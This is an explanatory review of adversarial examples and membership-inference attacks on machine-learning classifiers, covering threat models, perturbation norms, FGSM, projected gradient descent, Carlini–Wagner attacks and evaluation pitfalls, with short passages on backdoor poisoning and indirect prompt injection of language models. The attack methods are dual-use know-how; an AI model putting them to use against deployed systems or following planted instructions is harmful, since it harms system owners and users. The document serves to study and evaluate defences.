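# Adversarial Examples and Inference Attacks on Machine-Learning Models, and How to Judge the Defences

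## The two kinds of attack, and how to state what the attacker can do

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from data. Its developers run a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers, the model's parameters, until the program's outputs fit a collection of examples. Two of the attacks peculiar to such programs happen once the model is in use. An attacker can change an input slightly so that the model gets it wrong, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. An attacker can also send the model many inputs and use its answers to work out something confidential about the examples it was trained on or how its owner built it. This is called an inference attack or privacy attack. Adversarial machine learning is the field that studies both kinds of attack and the defences against them.

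Two invented cases illustrate the two kinds of attack. In the first, a car's camera feeds a model that classifies road signs. Somebody alters a stop sign, and the model labels it a speed-limit sign. In the second, a hospital has built a model from the records of patients it treated for a particular infection. The model estimates the risk of complications, and the hospital lets outside clinics use it over the internet. An outsider who has one person's medical details submits them, perhaps with small variations, and judges from the answers that this person's record was among those the hospital used. All the records came from infected patients, so the outsider has learned the person's diagnosis. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), a survey that sets out privacy attacks as formal games, gives a similar clinical example.

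### What a classifier computes

Both models are classifiers, which are programs that assign an input to one of a fixed list of classes. The sign classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers from 0 to 255, with three per pixel for red, green and blue. It uses these to compute one raw number, called a logit, for each class. Suppose a photograph of a stop sign gives logits of 4 for "stop", 2 for "speed limit" and 1 for "give way". A function called softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1 by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Here the powers are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the final numbers, called confidence scores, are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The class with the highest score becomes the label. Despite their name, the scores are not guaranteed to match how often the classifier is right, so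 answers with a score of 0.84 may not be right 84% of the time.

The loss measures how badly the scores fit the true answer. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the score for the true class. For the photograph above, this is −ln 0.844, or 0.17. If altering the picture changed the logits to 2.5, 3 and 1, the score for "stop" would drop to 0.35, the loss would rise to 1.05 and the label would change to "speed limit".

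The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number. A slope of 2 means that raising that number by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. Developers train a model by computing the slopes for its parameters on a small batch of examples, moving every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeating with the next batch. The examples together are called the training set. An attacker can use the same arithmetic but hold the parameters fixed, compute the slopes for the pixels, and change the pixels to raise the loss.

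Developers also keep back a test set, examples that play no part in training. Clean accuracy is the share of these inputs, unaltered, that the model gets right. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) points out that any sufficiently large network can reach 100% accuracy on its training set, and that it is harder to do well on other examples. The paper's demonstration model, an image classifier built with the standard precautions, scored 92% on test images, 8 points below its training accuracy. Such gaps make it possible to decide whether a given record was in the training set, which is called membership inference. Training lowers the loss on the records in the set, so a record with an unusually low loss is, on average, more likely to be a member.

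### Where the attacks came from

Spammers were early attackers of machine-learning models. They misspelled the words that filters counted against them and padded their messages with words typical of legitimate mail, as Biggio and Roli (2017) describe in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field. In 2004, *Adversarial Classification*, by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, objected that essentially all data-mining methods assumed that the data didn't depend on what the data miner did. Spammers violate this assumption by changing their messages to get past the filter, whose performance can fall quickly once it is in use. A year later, Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter perfectly. It gave efficient procedures for learning enough about a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of a message, to attack it.

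Biggio and Roli complain that many later papers date the whole field from 2014, when attention turned to neural networks. The work that prompted this shift appeared in 2013. Two groups independently used gradients to find misleading inputs, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Biggio and colleagues applied the method to linear models and small neural networks. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) applied it to deep networks for recognising images and coined the term "adversarial example".

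Given an image x and a wrong label, Szegedy and colleagues used optimisation to search for the smallest change r that makes the classifier give x + r that label while keeping every pixel value within its legal range. They altered a series of correctly classified photographs so that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled all of them "ostrich". The average change over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps that a colour value can take. On pictures of handwritten digits, computed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of the attacked networks to zero, whereas random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which makes the digits hardly readable to a person, still left half of them correctly classified.

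Inference attacks originated separately, in statistics. Vassilev and colleagues trace them to Dinur and Nissim, who showed how to reconstruct individual records from a database's answers to aggregate questions, and to Homer and colleagues, who used summary statistics of genomic data to work out whether a given person's data was included. Statisticians called this second attack "tracing", and the term "membership inference" came into use when researchers applied it to machine-learning models.

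Neither attack changes the training data, unlike poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or alters training examples so that the model is already faulty when it goes into use. In a common form of poisoning, the backdoor, an attacker adds a small patch to some of the training pictures and changes their labels, and the finished model then mislabels any picture that carries the patch. A sticker on a stop sign might therefore be an adversarial example computed against a sound model or the trigger for a backdoor planted months earlier, and the two can look the same to an observer. A tester who examines only how the finished model responds to small alterations could easily miss the backdoor.

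Attackers can also hide instructions in text. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is to process through the same channel, so the model can follow a sentence planted in a web page as if it were a command. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection and liken it to SQL injection, a decades-old trick for smuggling commands into databases. Indirect prompt injection depends on the meaning of the planted words, whereas the perturbation in an adversarial example (the change added to the original input) need not mean anything.

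### Writing a threat model

A claim that a model "resists attack" is meaningless until someone states which attacks it resists. A threat model defines those attacks by stating what the attacker wants, knows, may change and may ask the model.

An attacker who alters inputs may want any error, such as a stop sign labelled as anything else, or one chosen error, such as a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. Most authors call these untargeted and targeted attacks, but Biggio and Roli use "targeted" for an attack on particular users or inputs, so it is safer to write the goal out. Any error is the easier goal, since causing a chosen error also achieves it. Questioning attacks can have goals besides membership. An attacker may want an unknown field of a partly known record (attribute inference), a fact about the training set as a whole, such as the share of patients from one minority, or the records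 themselves. Salem and colleagues took five privacy goals and proved, for every ordered pair, either that security against one implies security against the other or that no such general implication exists. A good result on membership therefore cannot simply replace a test for another goal.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the model's parameters and gradients, to black-box access, where the attacker sees only its answers. Salem and colleagues note that installing a model on customers' devices gives white-box access to any malicious customer, which could well include the owner of a car. Vassilev and colleagues give a different reason for assuming full knowledge, which is that it lets testers see how a system performs in the worst case. Biggio and Roli doubt that anyone attacks in complete ignorance. Adding code that never runs to a malicious program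 achieves nothing against a detector that watches programs running, so the attacker must know at least what sort of features the detector uses.

The statement of what the attacker can do should also cover what the attacker knows about the defence. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, frame this as a question of who moves first. If the attacker must choose a method first, the defender can collect samples of its output and train on them. If the defender must choose first, the attacker can design an attack for that particular defence, which researchers call an adaptive attack.

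The form of the answer also affects how much an attacker can learn. The hospital's service might return a risk score to six decimal places, a score rounded to the nearest tenth, or the single word "high". An attacker who knows the patient's true outcome can compute the loss directly from a precise score, but has to infer it indirectly from a bare label. Language models return text, and some services also return the probabilities of the words. The number of queries matters for the same reason, where a query is one input and the answer returned for it. Salem and colleagues include the limit in the game as a counter that goes up by one with each query, and after the Nth query the model returns nothing. A limit per account is weaker than a limit per attacker, because one person can open several accounts.

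### Putting a number on the permitted change

To limit the perturbation, a tester needs a measure of its size, called a norm. The three norms in common use can rank the same changes differently. If an attacker changes the pixel values of a three-pixel greyscale image from 100, 150 and 200 to 108, 150 and 194, the perturbation is +8, 0 and −6.

- The ℓ0 norm counts the values that changed: 2.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length: √(8² + 0² + 6²) = 10.
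- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change: 8.

Suppose instead that the attacker raises one pixel by 50 and leaves the other two unchanged. The ℓ0 norm is now 1, while the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms are both 50. A rule of "at most one pixel" permits this change and forbids the earlier one, while a rule of "at most 8 steps per pixel" does the reverse.

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation that a threat model allows. Researchers usually rescale colour values from the range 0 to 255 to the range 0 to 1, so one step is 1/255. A budget of ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, about 0.031, lets every colour value change by at most 8 steps, so a mid-grey of 128 may end up anywhere from 120 to 136. A person comparing the two pictures may notice a faint grain on clear sky or a white wall, but probably nothing on leaves or gravel. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still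 classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried within the budget.

A perturbation budget is almost useless without its norm. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If they are scaled from 0–255 to 0–1, changing every value by 8 of the original steps gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.74. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives almost the same ℓ2 norm, 1.73, but an ℓ∞ norm of 1 instead of 0.03.

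### Membership inference as a game

In the hospital's case, the attacker may submit anything and succeeds by guessing correctly. Following earlier work by Yeom and colleagues, Salem and colleagues describe this as a game between a challenger and a guesser.

1. The challenger draws a training set of n records at random from some population.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads, the challenger picks one record from the training set; on tails, the challenger draws a fresh record from the population.
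3. The challenger trains a model on the training set.
4. The guesser receives the record and the model, and also knows the training procedure, the number n and what the population looks like.
5. The guesser answers "member" or "non-member", and wins if the answer is right.

A tester at the hospital can play both parts, since the hospital knows who the members are. Published versions of the game differ in small ways. For example, Carlini and colleagues let the guesser only query the model, and they require the fresh record to come from outside the training set. Such differences can change results substantially, so a report should state which rules the tester used.

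Blind guessing is right half the time in the coin-flip game, so an attacker's success rate has to be corrected for it. The usual correction is the advantage, which is the attacker's success rate minus the rate achievable without the model, divided by the largest possible improvement over that rate. A guesser who is right 60% of the time in the coin-flip game has an advantage of (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. An attacker who guesses a medical attribute that 90% of patients share, and is right 92% of the time, has the same advantage, (0.92 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0.2, although 92% sounds much more alarming than 60%.

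How the record is chosen matters as much. Testing on records drawn at random measures the risk to an average patient. An attacker who can choose the record will pick an unusual one, such as that of a ninety-year-old with a rare combination of illnesses, which the model would probably get wrong unless it had trained on it. Salem and colleagues describe letting the attacker choose as a way to measure the worst case, and as the usual setting for an audit.

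### The two cases filled in

The figures here are illustrative, but a threat model with any of these rows blank would leave a reader unable to repeat the test.

| | Traffic-sign classifier | Hospital risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A chosen error: a stop sign labelled "speed limit" | Decide whether a given record was in the training set |
| Knowledge | White-box: parameters, gradients and any defence in place | Black-box: the model's purpose and input fields, the person's details and outcome, and similar records from elsewhere |
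| Starting point | Every stop-sign photograph in the test set | Records drawn half from the training set and half from similar patients outside it |
| Permitted change | Each colour value by at most 8/255 (ℓ∞) | None to the stored data; any well-formed record as a query |
| Answer returned | All confidence scores | One risk score, rounded to two decimals |
| Queries | Unlimited, with the computing effort stated | 1,000 per attacker, across all accounts |
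| Success | Share of attempts that end in "speed limit" | Share of members found while wrongly naming at most 1 non-member in 1,000 |

In the hospital's column, the non-members must be similar patients with the same infection, because a guesser could otherwise tell infected people from healthy ones by their blood values and win without learning anything from the model. Carlini and colleagues argue for measuring success by the number of members found at a very low rate of false accusations. In a district of 50,000 people, 500 of them in the training set, an attacker who wrongly names 10% of the non-members makes 4,950 false accusations, so about nine in ten accusations are wrong even if the attacker finds all 500 members. If the attacker wrongly names only 1 in 1,000 non-members, there are about 50 false accusations, and two in three accusations are correct even if the attacker finds only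 100 members. The attacker needs similar records from elsewhere because Carlini and colleagues use such records to train reference models with and without the record in question, then check which group the hospital's answer resembles more.

The sign classifier's column has a more serious problem. It assumes that the attacker starts from a picture they did not choose and can change it only by a small amount, measured in some norm. Gilmer and colleagues found these rules in well over fifty papers on defences, and argue that they match no real security problem. Somebody who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no expertise and works every time. Somebody streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture or film a television screen, since viewers will put up with the result. A spammer who composes an image from scratch has no starting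 picture. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would need the change to be undetectable, and found no convincing example. Norms are also a poor measure of visibility. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable to a person but very large in all the usual norms. Gilmer and colleagues would rather have a threat model state what the attacker must preserve, such as the content of the video, the working of the malicious program, or the appearance of an ordinary face to a guard.

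Real attacks give this some support. Vassilev and colleagues mention attackers who evaded a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages by cropping, masking and blurring images, without using optimisation.

Defenders of small budgets can reply that they are a minimum test, which is right for an attacker who submits image files, for example to a content filter. If the classifier fails when no colour value moves by more than 8 steps, it will also fail against anyone who can make those changes and larger ones. Gilmer and colleagues themselves observe that a more powerful adversary can always mimic a weaker one. The argument is less convincing for road signs. A person with stickers can change one patch of a sign by far more than 8 steps but cannot adjust every colour value in the camera's picture by a chosen few, so neither this attacker nor the one who submits files can do everything the other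 can. Failing at 8/255 still shows that ordinary pictures lie close to ones the classifier gets wrong, but passing is very weak evidence that it resists stickers. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a defence would be of doubtful value to a car if it passed the test by a method that made it misread more unaltered signs.

### How NIST and the EU divide the field

The March 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy first separates predictive systems, such as the two classifiers here, from generative ones. It then sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The three goals for attacks on predictive systems are to disrupt the service (availability), make it give wrong outputs (integrity) and extract restricted information (privacy). Generative systems add a fourth goal, bypassing the restrictions on what a model may produce. Adversarial examples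 come under integrity, as "evasion", and require control over the inputs at the time of use. Membership inference and model extraction, the theft of a model's parameters or design, come under privacy and require query access. Each class of attack has an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion and NISTAML.033 for membership inference. Since June 2025, the catalogue page for NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) has carried a notice of an error on page x, where the index of identifiers begins, so it is better to copy identifiers from the body of the document.

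Vassilev and colleagues note that traditional computer security uses "confidentiality" where their own field says "privacy". European law also uses "confidentiality". Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for systems the Act classes as high-risk. On the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, and paragraph 5 covers outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. Researchers make a similar distinction. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes non-adversarial or "natural" robustness as often concerning shifts in the data, with no attacker involved.

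Paragraph 5 requires measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. It describes adversarial examples as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". This is broader than any norm-based definition and would cover the bag over the stop sign. The article does not define confidentiality attacks, though membership inference and model extraction fit the ordinary meaning of the term. It sets no budget, query limit or pass mark. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article does not expressly require them to declare its accuracy under attack.

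None of this is binding yet, because a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in the regulated products that Annex I covers. The date for the hospital's model would depend on which annex makes it high-risk. Providers who follow the official harmonised standards will be presumed to comply, but by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

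## Crafting misleading inputs with full access to the model

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues relied on white-box access for their search and had to solve a full optimisation problem for each picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the work to a single step. They derived this step by working out how a small change to the input affects a model much simpler than a neural network.

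### The fast gradient sign method

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products, and chooses between two classes by the sign of the total. Suppose one distinguishes handwritten 7s from 3s in greyscale pictures of 28 by 28 pixels. It has 784 inputs, each scaled between 0 and 1, and a positive total means "7". An attacker who wants a 7 classified as a 3 has to reduce the total, which they can do by lowering pixels with positive weights and raising pixels with negative weights. The best attack under an ℓ∞ budget therefore moves every pixel by the full ε, against the sign of its weight. If there are n pixels and the average size of a weight is m, the total falls by ε × m × n.

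If every weight has size 0.05 and ε is 8/255 (about 0.0314), the attack lowers the score by 784 × 0.05 × 0.0314 = 1.23, so a picture that scored +0.8 now scores −0.43 and its label changes. This ignores pixels that are already fully black or white and can move only one way. If every pixel instead moves by the same 8 steps but is equally likely to go up or down, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is only √784 × 0.05 × 0.0314 = 0.04. The picture still scores about 0.8, although to a person the two changes look like much the same faint grain. The attack shifts the score √n times as far as random noise of equal size typically does, which is 28 times here and 388 times for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

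However, the original score is also a sum of 784 terms and need not be small. A picture that started at +5 would still score +3.77 after this attack. Experiments are needed to find how often real pictures start close enough to zero for the attack to succeed. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier on real 3s and 7s from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. It got 1.6% of unaltered test digits wrong, and 99% wrong when they were altered with ε = 0.25, about eight times the budget in the example.

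A neural network has no fixed weight for each pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that its gradient would serve instead, because designers build networks mostly from parts that respond in a nearly linear way, which makes them easier to train. This gives the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here L(x, y) is the loss for input x and true label y, and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the input values. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label t computes the loss for t and subtracts the sign term instead of adding it: x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t)). Both versions need one gradient computation per picture.

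This method produced the field's best-known picture. GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After Goodfellow and colleagues changed each colour value by about one step out of 255, it labelled the image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, used this panda to introduce the method five years later. High confidence in wrong answers was common. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a small neural network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. Training a network on digits with random noise of the same size hardly helped, and it still mislabelled 86.2% of the altered digits.

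### Projected gradient descent

A gradient describes the slope at one point. Once a single large step has moved every pixel by 8 intensity levels, some of the slopes will have changed sign, and the step will have pushed those pixels the wrong way. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recomputes the slopes after each. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard test within a fixed budget.

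1. Choose the budget ε, the step size α and the number of steps k.
2. Add to each value of the original picture a random amount between −ε and +ε.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
4. Move every value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Project: pull any value that is now more than ε from its original back to that limit, and any value outside 0–255 back into range.
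6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there have been k updates.
7. Start again from step 2 as often as computing time allows, and count the attack as successful if any run ends in a wrong label.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 and α = 2. If the random start moves a colour value from 128 to 125 and the slope stays positive, the next five steps take it to 127, 129, 131, 133 and 135. A sixth step would take it to 137, but the projection returns it to the limit of 136. Without the projection, the attack would soon exceed the limit set by the threat model, and its success would not show that the model is vulnerable within that limit.

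The step size has to suit the number of steps. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) sets it at 2.5 × ε / k, where ε is the limit on how far each value can change and k is the number of steps. With ε = 8 and k = 20, the step is 1, so a value can move from its original to the limit in 8 steps, or from one limit to the other in 16. A step of 0.1 would move a value by at most 2 over the whole run, leaving most of the allowed change unused. A step of 16 would move values straight from one limit to the other, so nothing in between would be tested.

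Random starts matter because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget, and each run climbs only the one it starts near. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of a few test images. The peaks it reached were about as far apart as randomly chosen points, but their heights were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher peaks. The evidence is good for the networks they examined, but they acknowledged that it could not rule out an isolated peak that gradients do not lead to.

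### The smallest change that works

Projected gradient descent uses the perturbation budget it is given, even if a smaller change would produce a wrong label. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that produces one. Szegedy and colleagues' original search was of this kind. DeepFool, a faster method, treats the network as if it were linear, calculates the nearest point at which the label would change, and moves towards it. It repeats these steps until the label changes.

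The most influential minimum-norm attack is by Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The difficulty they had to solve is that a label either changes or does not, which gives an optimiser no slope to follow. They replaced the label with a quantity that falls gradually as the wrong class t catches up. Their ℓ2 attack looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

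‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f = max(highest logit among the other classes − logit of t, −κ)

In the stop-sign example from the previous section, the logits were 4 for "stop", 2 for "speed limit" and 1 for "give way". If t is "speed limit" and κ is 0, f starts at 4 − 2 = 2. A perturbation that changes the logits to 2.5, 3 and 1 brings the difference to −0.5, so f is 0 and cannot fall further. The optimiser can then improve its objective only by shrinking the perturbation. Setting κ to 1 would make it continue until "speed limit" led by 1, which produces a larger perturbation and a more confident mistake.

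The constant c sets the weight given to a wrong label relative to the size of the perturbation. When c was below 0.1, the attack on MNIST rarely succeeded, because leaving the picture alone gave a lower objective value. Above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest value that works, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success. They keep pixels within the legal range by writing each as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and letting the optimiser adjust w. They also start from several random points near the original. Finally, they round every pixel to a whole intensity level. Rounding can undo an attack this precise, so where necessary they repair the result one pixel at a time.

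Their choice of logits was important. Of the seven versions of f they tried, two differed only in that one compared logits and the other compared confidence scores. In one set of trials with random target classes, the version with logits succeeded every time and the version with scores succeeded 44% of the time. When a classifier is very sure of its answer, softmax pushes the scores so close to 0 and 1 that their slopes almost vanish, which leaves the optimiser with little information about how to change the input. In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner used logits to make Inception v3, a classifier of large photographs, mislabel pictures by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

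A minimum-norm attack returns a distance for each picture. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Adversarial Frontiers* that this distance is an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that fools the model. If an attack succeeds with a perturbation of size 7, a better search might still find one of size 5. Suppose an attack on five pictures finds distances of 2, 5, 7, 9 and 14 steps. At a budget of 8, two of the five survive, so the measured robust accuracy is 40%; at a budget of 4 it is 80%. The same five runs give the measured robust accuracy at every budget, and a better attack could only lower these figures.

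### Which attack to use, and when it has not finished

A fixed budget suits a test whose threat model already includes one, or whose result must be comparable with published figures. It also takes much less computation. Twenty steps from each of twenty random starts take 400 gradient computations per picture. In their trials, Carlini and Wagner used 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 computations, although they found that 1,000 steps usually came close to the final result.

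Finding the smallest change that alters the label is more informative than attacking at a fixed budget ε when nobody can justify a particular ε, when the tester wants to know which inputs are most fragile, or when two models are similarly robust and their ranking might depend on the budget. The altered inputs lie just past the point where the label changes, so recompressing the file may be enough to undo the error. An attacker who needs the error to survive would set κ above 0 or use the whole of a fixed budget. Many published evaluations use AutoAttack, a preset sequence of four attacks, at one budget. Scionis and colleagues would replace that single result with a curve covering the full range of budgets.

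An attack that stops too early makes a model look robust. Mądry and colleagues' results for an MNIST network they trained on adversarial examples show how much this can matter.

| Attack (ε = 0.3) | Steps | Random starts | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 1 | none | 95.6% |
| Projected gradient descent | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| Projected gradient descent | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
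| Projected gradient descent | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| Projected gradient descent | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

A tester who stopped at the first row would have estimated the network's error rate under attack at 4.4%, when it was at least 10.7%. Accuracy was still falling in the last row, so 89.3% is best read as an upper limit on the network's accuracy under attack.

The simplest check is to double the steps and the starts and see whether robust accuracy drops. The tester should also plot the loss during a run. If it is still rising at the last step, the run was too short, and if different starts end at very different losses, there were too few starts. With a minimum-norm attack, the equivalent signs are that the distances keep shrinking as the steps increase, or that the search for c ends at the edge of its range.

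A very large budget exposes cruder failures of an attack. An attacker who may change each pixel by more than half its range can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. Mądry and colleagues used this argument against a paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. The paper's attack, a fast gradient sign test, must have missed adversarial examples. A flat loss doesn't prove that an attack has found the worst case either, since some defences flatten the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on softened labels, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it every time.

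### Why adversarial examples exist

Researchers can produce these inputs at will, but they disagree about why the inputs exist. The disagreement matters in practice because each explanation implies a different defence.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to linearity. If a network behaves almost like the linear classifier above, adversarial examples should fill broad regions in certain directions, and a less linear model should resist them. They pushed a picture of a 4 further and further along the direction given by the fast gradient sign method and found that the logits changed in nearly straight lines and that wrong labels persisted over long stretches. They also tested a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point. It mislabelled 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. Such networks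 generalise poorly, however, and the strongly non-linear deep networks that the team tried were hard to train. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, raise two objections to the linearity explanation: some adversarial examples lie where the classifier is not locally linear, and less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. Linearity explains well why a single, quickly computed step so often works, but it is hard to defend as a full account of adversarial examples.

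A second group of theories is based on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. One example is a classifier that gets 1% of its inputs wrong, where the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions. The arrangement most favourable to robustness puts all the errors in one round cap. Even then, half of all inputs lie within about 0.08 of an error, while two inputs chosen at random are typically 1.4 apart. Doubling that margin would require cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to less than 2 in a million. If real data were like this, no training method could give useful robustness without near-perfect accuracy.

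Real photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere. Ilyas and colleagues point out that people have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard datasets, which would be impossible if there were a strict geometric barrier. Schmidt and colleagues add that one of the published limits would also apply to human vision. But people recognise most adversarial examples easily, so the theory does not explain the difference between people and machines.

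Schmidt and colleagues think the classifiers have seen too little data. They analysed a simple case with two classes, each a cloud of points in d dimensions, with centres on opposite sides of zero. At the noise level they chose, a single labelled example is enough to build a classifier that gets at most 1% of unaltered points wrong. But to resist an ℓ∞ attack of constant size, any learning method needs a number of examples that grows roughly with √d, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture. This is because a few examples give only a rough estimate of the centres. If every coordinate of that estimate is smaller than the attack size, the attacker can subtract the estimate from all the points of one class and add it to all the points of the other. Someone who has seen only those examples then cannot tell the classes apart.

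Their experiment on CIFAR-10 fits this account. Under attack, a network trained against projected gradient descent correctly classified nearly all its training pictures but only 47% of new ones. It correctly classified about 87% of unaltered test pictures, so mainly its robustness had failed to generalise. If the account is right, more training data should keep improving robust accuracy long after clean accuracy has levelled off. Schmidt and colleagues saw this pattern on a collection of more than 600,000 house-number pictures. They found an exception in nearly black-and-white data such as MNIST, where turning every pixel fully black or fully white removes small perturbations and much of the need for extra data. Robustness on MNIST is therefore weak evidence of robustness on photographs.

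### Features that people do not use

Ilyas and colleagues object that a shortage of data can't explain one of their own results. They argue that many adversarial examples work by changing evidence that people don't notice but that does indicate the class. They define a feature as any number computed from the input, such as how furry a picture looks. With the two classes written as +1 and −1, a feature is useful if its product with the true label is positive on average. It is robust if this average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst change allowed. If the average is +0.3 on ordinary pictures and −0.2 under attack, the feature is useful but not robust. Ordinary training uses any feature that lowers the loss, whether or not it is robust.

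"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether adversarial perturbations are meaningless quirks of the classifier they fool. The researchers took a CIFAR-10 picture, say of a dog, perturbed it slightly until an ordinary classifier called it a cat, and changed its label to "cat". They did this to the whole training set, trained a new classifier only on the result, and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels. To a person the new training set looks mislabelled, because its "cats" are dogs, ships and horses. If the perturbations were meaningless, the new classifier should have done no better than chance (10%). It scored 63.3%, against 95.3% for a classifier trained on the original data.

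In that version the wrong labels were random. A small random perturbation can leave slight traces of robust features that match the new label, and these might account for some of the 63.3%. A stricter version gave each class its own fixed wrong label, so that all dogs became "cats", for example. The robust features then always indicated the wrong class, so a classifier that learned the visible shapes would call real dogs cats and score close to zero. The new classifier still scored 43.7%. In Schmidt and colleagues' model, by contrast, an adversarial example could serve as a training example of the wrong class only if the attack was so strong that no robust classifier existed.

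If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a defence has to stop the model from using predictive information, which will probably reduce its clean accuracy. They removed such information from the training pictures by using a robust classifier to rebuild them with mainly the features it relied on. Ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures then produced a fairly robust classifier. They also see Schmidt and colleagues' result as a natural consequence of their own account, since a learner that discards part of the evidence in each example needs more examples.

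The relabelling experiment shows that some adversarial examples carry useful features, but not that all do. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a new classifier could learn nothing that generalised. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights. A defender who removed non-robust features from the data would therefore still be left with the bugs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the word "useful", which it reserves for features that give good representations under several ways of learning. The relabelling experiment tested only one, learning from labelled pictures.

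The most recent of these explanations concerns superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of neuron activity and letting the directions overlap slightly. The overlap causes little trouble on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that an attacker can activate many overlapping features together. If 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and the attacker activates each by 0.2, the target receives a false signal of 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, although each feature contributes only 0.02.

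Gorton and Lewis tested this on toy networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased the packing, and vulnerability rose with it, apart from one dip. Training the toy networks on adversarial examples reduced the packing, so the effect ran in both directions. The evidence from real networks is less direct. They examined versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, with a tool that separates a layer's activity into features. The activity of the more robust versions was easier to reconstruct from a fixed number of features, which suggests less packing. Projected gradient descent raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while the single-step attack raised it only to 128.

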